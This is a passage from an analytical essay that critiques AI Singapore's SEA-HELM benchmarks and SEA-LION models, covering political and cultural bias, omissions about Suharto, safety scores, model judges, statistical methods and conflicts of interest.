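Teo's claim is about values, and AI Singapore's own culture tests cannot settle it. Some of the best evidence comes from the survey-based research that Susanto and colleagues find inadequate. Leong and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic study that used 2,556 questions on global issues. Anthropic's model gave answers closer to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries than to opinion elsewhere. That supports Teo's general point, though "West Coast" is his own addition. Researchers can make this comparison only by asking people in many countries the same questions, so they cannot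 make it with a test written by and for Filipinos.

Recent versions of SEA-LION start from American or Chinese models and may keep some of their biases. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, noted in January 2025 that developers trying to escape Western bias may import it by building on Western models, and that Alibaba's Qwen may carry views filtered to suit the Chinese government.

Others quoted in the same newspaper report worried about the rebalancing. Nuurrianti Jalli, a communications scholar at Oklahoma State University, warned that models trained on censored or one-sided text might "fail to surface" human rights abuses, corruption and valid criticism of those in power. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, saw "a real risk of government-backed models instilling a revisionist view of history". AI Singapore replied that relying entirely on Western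 models would perpetuate different biases. That is true, but a model can avoid American bias and still repeat a government's account of itself.

The report's example was Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades after an army-led campaign of mass killing in 1965 and 1966. GPT-4's and Llama 2's answers about him included his poor human rights record, while SEA-LION's answer focused largely on his achievements.

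Fulcrum's *The SEA-LION Can Roar* describes a similar comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. SEA-LION's answer acknowledged that Suharto's style could be called authoritarian, but also presented him as a military leader who wanted to modernise Indonesia. The article describes this answer as more balanced than GPT-4's, which emphasised corruption and human rights, and says it would "most likely resonate well with the Indonesian people". SEA-LLM, another regional model, was as negative as GPT-4, so regional training does not always produce a more favourable answer.

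Both accounts show only a few individual answers, which is too few to establish a pattern. But Fulcrum's standard is a bad one for history, because an answer can resonate with people when it leaves out what they would rather not hear or were never taught in school. An answer about Suharto that resonates with some Indonesians for these reasons may not resonate with the families of his victims, who are also Indonesian.

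### Testing for official narratives

A test for this fault would have to score what an answer leaves out. SEA-NLI includes politics among its categories, but the model only has to judge how two supplied sentences relate. A model could get every question about Suharto right and still omit the killings when a student asks who he was. The open-ended version of KALAHI has a more suitable format, because its grading criteria for a question about Suharto could require the killings and the corruption as well as the economic growth. Historians independent of the government concerned would have to write these criteria.

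The test would also need to include honesty, which KALAHI leaves out. The omission does little damage there because KALAHI covers topics like food, courtship and etiquette. In politics, a rule that treats illegal or taboo answers as harmful would penalise true statements wherever the law forbids criticism of a ruler. Safety tests carry the same risk. The later version of the safety benchmark, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2026), lists "culturally sensitive political speech" among the region's concerns. If annotators label criticism of a government as harmful because it offends people, a model can look safe by repeating the official line.

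More raters would help only if they included people likely to disagree, such as members of minorities and critics of the government, and if the results showed the disagreement instead of an average. The questions should cover several countries, including Singapore. Because Singapore's government pays for SEA-LION, it would be useful to check whether the model's answers are as frank about detention without trial in Singapore as they are about abuses in Indonesia or Myanmar. Someone other than AI Singapore should write the questions for that check.

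Singapore has already run one exercise with some of these features. According to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to get biased answers from SEA-LION, Claude, Llama and Cohere's Aya, in English and in regional languages. They were looking for cultural stereotypes, which a reader can spot in the answer itself, whereas they would have to know about a massacre already to notice that an answer had left it out.

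## How the tests have been received

SEA-HELM has passed peer review, and AI Singapore's corporate partners quote its rankings in their publicity. Few researchers outside AI Singapore and its partners have published results from it, and published criticism is even rarer. Two research papers criticize the tests in a sentence or two each. The other objections follow from the methods AI Singapore describes in its own papers, and it has since acted on some of these objections.

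### Publication and use

The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper by Susanto and colleagues in July 2025, in the Findings volume of its annual conference. Findings is for papers that pass peer review but aren't selected for the main programme. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound but don't normally rerun its tests.

Susanto and colleagues also reported that SEA-HELM had recently become part of HELM, the Stanford software that inspired it. People who already used HELM could then run the Southeast Asian tests with the same tools. But according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which usually means that developers fix faults but add little. SEA-HELM can continue without Stanford because AI Singapore runs its own leaderboard.

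The most visible users are companies whose models AI Singapore builds on. Google plotted regional averages to present a SEA-LION version of Gemma. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) leads with the claim that the joint model ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models under 200 billion parameters. That limit excludes DeepSeek-R1, the best open model in the 2025 paper. The release also says that AI Singapore, one of the model's two makers, ran the evaluation. Computer Weekly attributed the ranking to AI Singapore, while TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) stated it as fact.

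Research use is harder to find. The clearest example is *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), a study of how well machine-translated training text prepares models for real text. It tests small models trained in Indonesian and Tamil on SEA-HELM's sentiment and inference questions. It also uses LINDSEA's grammar items to check whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. The paper calls the SEA-HELM test sets "native", which is right for Indonesian but apparently wrong for Tamil, where both sets of questions are translations. This is an unfortunate mistake in a study that depends on the difference between translated and native text.

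*Mangosteen* (2025), a paper about an open collection of Thai text, also cites SEA-HELM.

### Other regional tests

Several of the competing tests are older than SEA-HELM, so they were not responses to it. SeaEval, which tests cultural reasoning among other things, dates from 2023. SEACrowd (2024) gathers datasets for nearly 1,000 languages, and Montalan, a co-author of SEA-HELM, worked on it too. Guo, Dou and colleagues (2024) combined 14 datasets in three languages in *SailCompass* and promoted it mainly for its reproducible results. Some of them work at Sea AI Lab, which helped to build the Sailor models. SeaExam and SeaBench also come partly from people who have their own model.

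In the most direct challenge, Han, Mishra and colleagues at Google Research wrote in *DeepSEA* (October 2026) that SEA-HELM covers only five languages and leaves out much of the region. The count was out of date, because SEA-HELM had already added Malay and Burmese, but the criticism still holds for Javanese, Sundanese, Cebuano and Ilocano, which *DeepSEA* covers along with eight other languages.

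Han and colleagues had professionals translate existing tests, an approach that AI Singapore's researchers try to avoid. Han's team acknowledges that translation may favour models trained on translated text, but it let them use the same maths and reading questions in English and every other language. In the scores below, maths results are percentages and reading results measure word overlap with the correct answer.

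| Model | Maths: English | Maths: four high-resource languages | Maths: eight low-resource languages | Reading: English | Reading: four high-resource languages | Reading: eight low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 96.0 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
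| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 37.9 |

The English columns allow a comparison that the SEA-HELM score tables do not. In maths, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores less than three points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, while Qwen2.5 7B scores 57 points lower. On these tasks, the warning that English scores mislead applies mostly to smaller models.

The table in *DeepSEA* shows that extra regional training made very little difference to SEA-LION's maths and reading. AI Singapore built this version of SEA-LION on Gemma, and the two models are never more than a point apart in the table. *DeepSEA* nevertheless describes SEA-LION's results as impressively competitive with general models of similar size and calls regional training "a vital strategy". The training may have helped more with culture, conversation or following instructions, which the paper doesn't test.

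*SEAHateCheck* (2026) tests whether models recognise hate speech. AI Singapore's SEA-LION models did well on it in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese without further training, and the authors think regional training data probably helped.

Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned as well or better when told to reason in English. When SEA-LION v4 27B summarised a text in English and then translated the summary, its score rose by 4.4 points in the low-resource languages and by 1.0 in the others. SEA-HELM gives its instructions in the local language, so its scores may understate how well the same model could perform if a developer had it work in English first.

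The other published criticism is in *WangchanThaiInstruct* (2025), which introduces a Thai dataset. It describes SEA-HELM and SEACrowd as collections of checked machine translations, and objects that such resources often use generic questions that miss deeper cultural nuances. The description is mostly wrong about SEA-HELM, because people translated nearly all of its translated material. The objection was fair at the time, because SEA-HELM had no Thai culture test, but it now has one in SEA-NLI.

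AI Singapore has also added other groups' tests to SEA-HELM. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, these now include Thai Exam, from the team behind the Thai model Typhoon, and Global MMLU-Lite, a knowledge test that several SEA-HELM authors co-wrote. Other new tests cover different areas. *SEA-BED* (2025), for example, tests embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings.

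### AI Singapore as tester and developer

AI Singapore chooses the tests, runs them, publishes the ranking and enters its own models in it. Singapore's National Research Foundation funds both the tests and the models under the same initiative. This arrangement alone is a reason for caution, although neither of the two critical papers contains an accusation that AI Singapore favours itself.

In the 2025 paper, a SEA-LION version of Gemma 2 9B and the ordinary Gemma 2 9B were the best models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Susanto and colleagues concluded that training small models for the region can greatly narrow the gap with the largest ones. This may well be true, but it is also the conclusion that best justifies AI Singapore's other work. The results could be biased without any cheating, because a team that decides which skills count towards the average also knows which skills to train.

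The main safeguard is that the evaluation code and the scores for each task are public, so an outsider can rerun a test or recalculate an average. Checking the text of *SEA-LION-v4.8* against the published tables turns up two small slips, both of which happen to favour SEA-LION. The summary says that the smaller model raised the regional score from 46.06 to 51.57, but 46.06 is the score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which AI Singapore blended in at the end. The model it started from, Nemotron 3 Nano, scored 46.89, so the gain is 4.7 points, not 5.5. The text also reports improvements in all seven languages, but in Thai the new model scored 62.60 and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 62.90.

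Google is in a similar position with *DeepSEA*, where its own Gemini 3.7 Flash comes first or joint first on every task. The two groups also overlap somewhat, since Trevor Cohn of Google Research also co-wrote *SEA-SafeguardBench* with Ngui. A ranking by an organisation with no model to promote would be more valuable than either, but none of the larger regional suites clearly offers one.

### Single runs and model judges

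Susanto and colleagues ran each model once for the 2025 paper and published no error bars. They explained that they had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, so they assumed a second run would give the same result. They added that other benchmarks also left out error bars.

This deals with only one source of error. A model that always gives the same answers would still score differently on a different set of questions. KALAHI has 150 prompts, and a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Correcting for guessing raises that to more than ten. The margin on an average of many tests is smaller, but a lead of a point or two could still be due to chance.

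AI Singapore has since changed the method. It now runs each model eight times at the model's normal settings and averages the results for each prompt, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8*. It then draws 2,000 random samples of the prompts and uses the variation in scores to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. This properly addresses the criticism, but the report's tables omit the intervals, so readers cannot tell whether the smaller SEA-LION's half-point lead over Nemotron 3 Nano in Indonesian is due to chance.

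In 2025, the conversation test used GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against those of GPT-3.5. Using one fixed opponent saves a great deal of money, because ranking 60 models takes 60 comparisons per question instead of the 1,770 needed to compare every pair. But OpenAI made both the judge and the opponent, as well as GPT-4o, which was one of the top two models in the ranking. If GPT-4 rated answers in its own style more highly, GPT-4o would have an advantage.

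Language is probably the bigger problem. GPT-4 had done worst in Tamil on the BHASA tests, but a later version judged which of two Tamil conversations was better. Tamil speakers could grade a sample of the same conversations to show how far to trust its judgments.

The stronger model that has since replaced GPT-3.5 as the opponent is also from OpenAI. The open-ended version of KALAHI uses a model as a judge too, but its criteria are specific, so the results depend less on the judge's preferences.

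### The safety score

Susanto and colleagues write that passing their safety tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for safe use, because nobody can list every unsafe reply in advance. This was especially true in 2025, when the only safety task was to label toxic text in four languages, since a model that recognises an abusive tweet can still write one when a user asks.

Regional training has had mixed effects on scores on the newer, broader safety test, *SEA-SafeguardBench*. In *SEA-LION-v4.8*, the larger model's Tamil safety score rises from 0 to 65.6, but its Indonesian score falls from 55.2 to 49.3 and its Filipino score from 45.2 to 41.9. It scores only 10.2 in Burmese. If a model must score well in a language to be ready for the public who speak it, this one is not ready for the Burmese public, however high its overall average.

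### Choosing a base model

SEA-HELM could be used to pick which outside model to build on, but AI Singapore has given other reasons for its choices. In Google DeepMind's account of the Gemma version, William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, says the team chose Gemma for its tokeniser, which handles the region's languages better than those of rival models. The team chose the 9-billion-parameter size because many places in the region cannot run anything much larger. Gemma 2 also did very well on SEA-HELM, which may have confirmed the choice.

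The test results are less likely to explain the move to Qwen. Alibaba Cloud emphasises that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and gives no test result as a reason for choosing it. In the 2025 scores, Gemma 2 27B had a higher regional average than the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, which would have been a reason to choose Gemma. Qwen3 is a newer model, though, and AI Singapore may have had better results for it. TechNode presented the move as a switch away from Meta, but early in 2026 GovInsider listed SEA-LION versions built on Meta's Llama as well as Gemma, Qwen and Apertus.

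AI Singapore's choice of NVIDIA's Nemotron for its September 2026 models is the best evidence that it does not choose base models by their test scores. Nemotron 3 Super scored 49.30 on SEA-HELM and only 4.98 in Burmese. Gemma 3 27B, less than a quarter of its size, scored 59.74 on a copy of the leaderboard from early 2026, although the tests may have changed in between. The tokeniser was not a reason to choose Nemotron either. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that the smaller Nemotron's tokeniser splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser did.

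Partnership may be part of the explanation, since the score tables credit the new models jointly to AI Singapore and NVIDIA. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Teo as saying that working with different players, even geopolitical competitors, gives Singaporeans an "opportunity to play at the global level".

### The argument in policy

Singapore's government has argued for regional models without relying on the tests. When Tan told the SEA-LION summit that the model was not competing on global leaderboards, he did not mention SEA-HELM. Four days earlier, Alibaba had advertised that the latest version of SEA-LION ranked first on SEA-HELM. The two statements are compatible because SEA-HELM is a regional leaderboard, but they show that SEA-LION's backers are happy to compete where they expect to do well.

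Policy writers have mostly relied on other evidence too. The Fulcrum article, by a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, used demonstrations that AI Singapore had supplied. In one, a user asked in Thai for an Indonesian-language description of ASEAN, the regional bloc. SEA-LION provided it, Llama 2 could not interpret the request, and SEA-LLM answered in Thai and listed Venezuela as a member. A developer can choose a prompt on which its own model wins, which a benchmark with fixed questions is meant to prevent. The article also reported that SEA-LION ranked behind GPT-4 in reasoning.

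The Carnegie Endowment argued more broadly that building regional models gives Southeast Asian countries skills and bargaining power with foreign suppliers. That benefit doesn't depend on SEA-LION outscoring other models. Carnegie also cited a small experiment in which ChatGPT correctly translated 28 of 30 sentences from Indonesian into English, 19 of 30 in the other direction, and none from English into Sundanese. It said it was difficult to assess whether developers found the regional models useful, and looked at how many people had starred each project on the code-sharing site GitHub. In late 2024, Llama 3 had about 27,500 stars and SEA-LION had 282.
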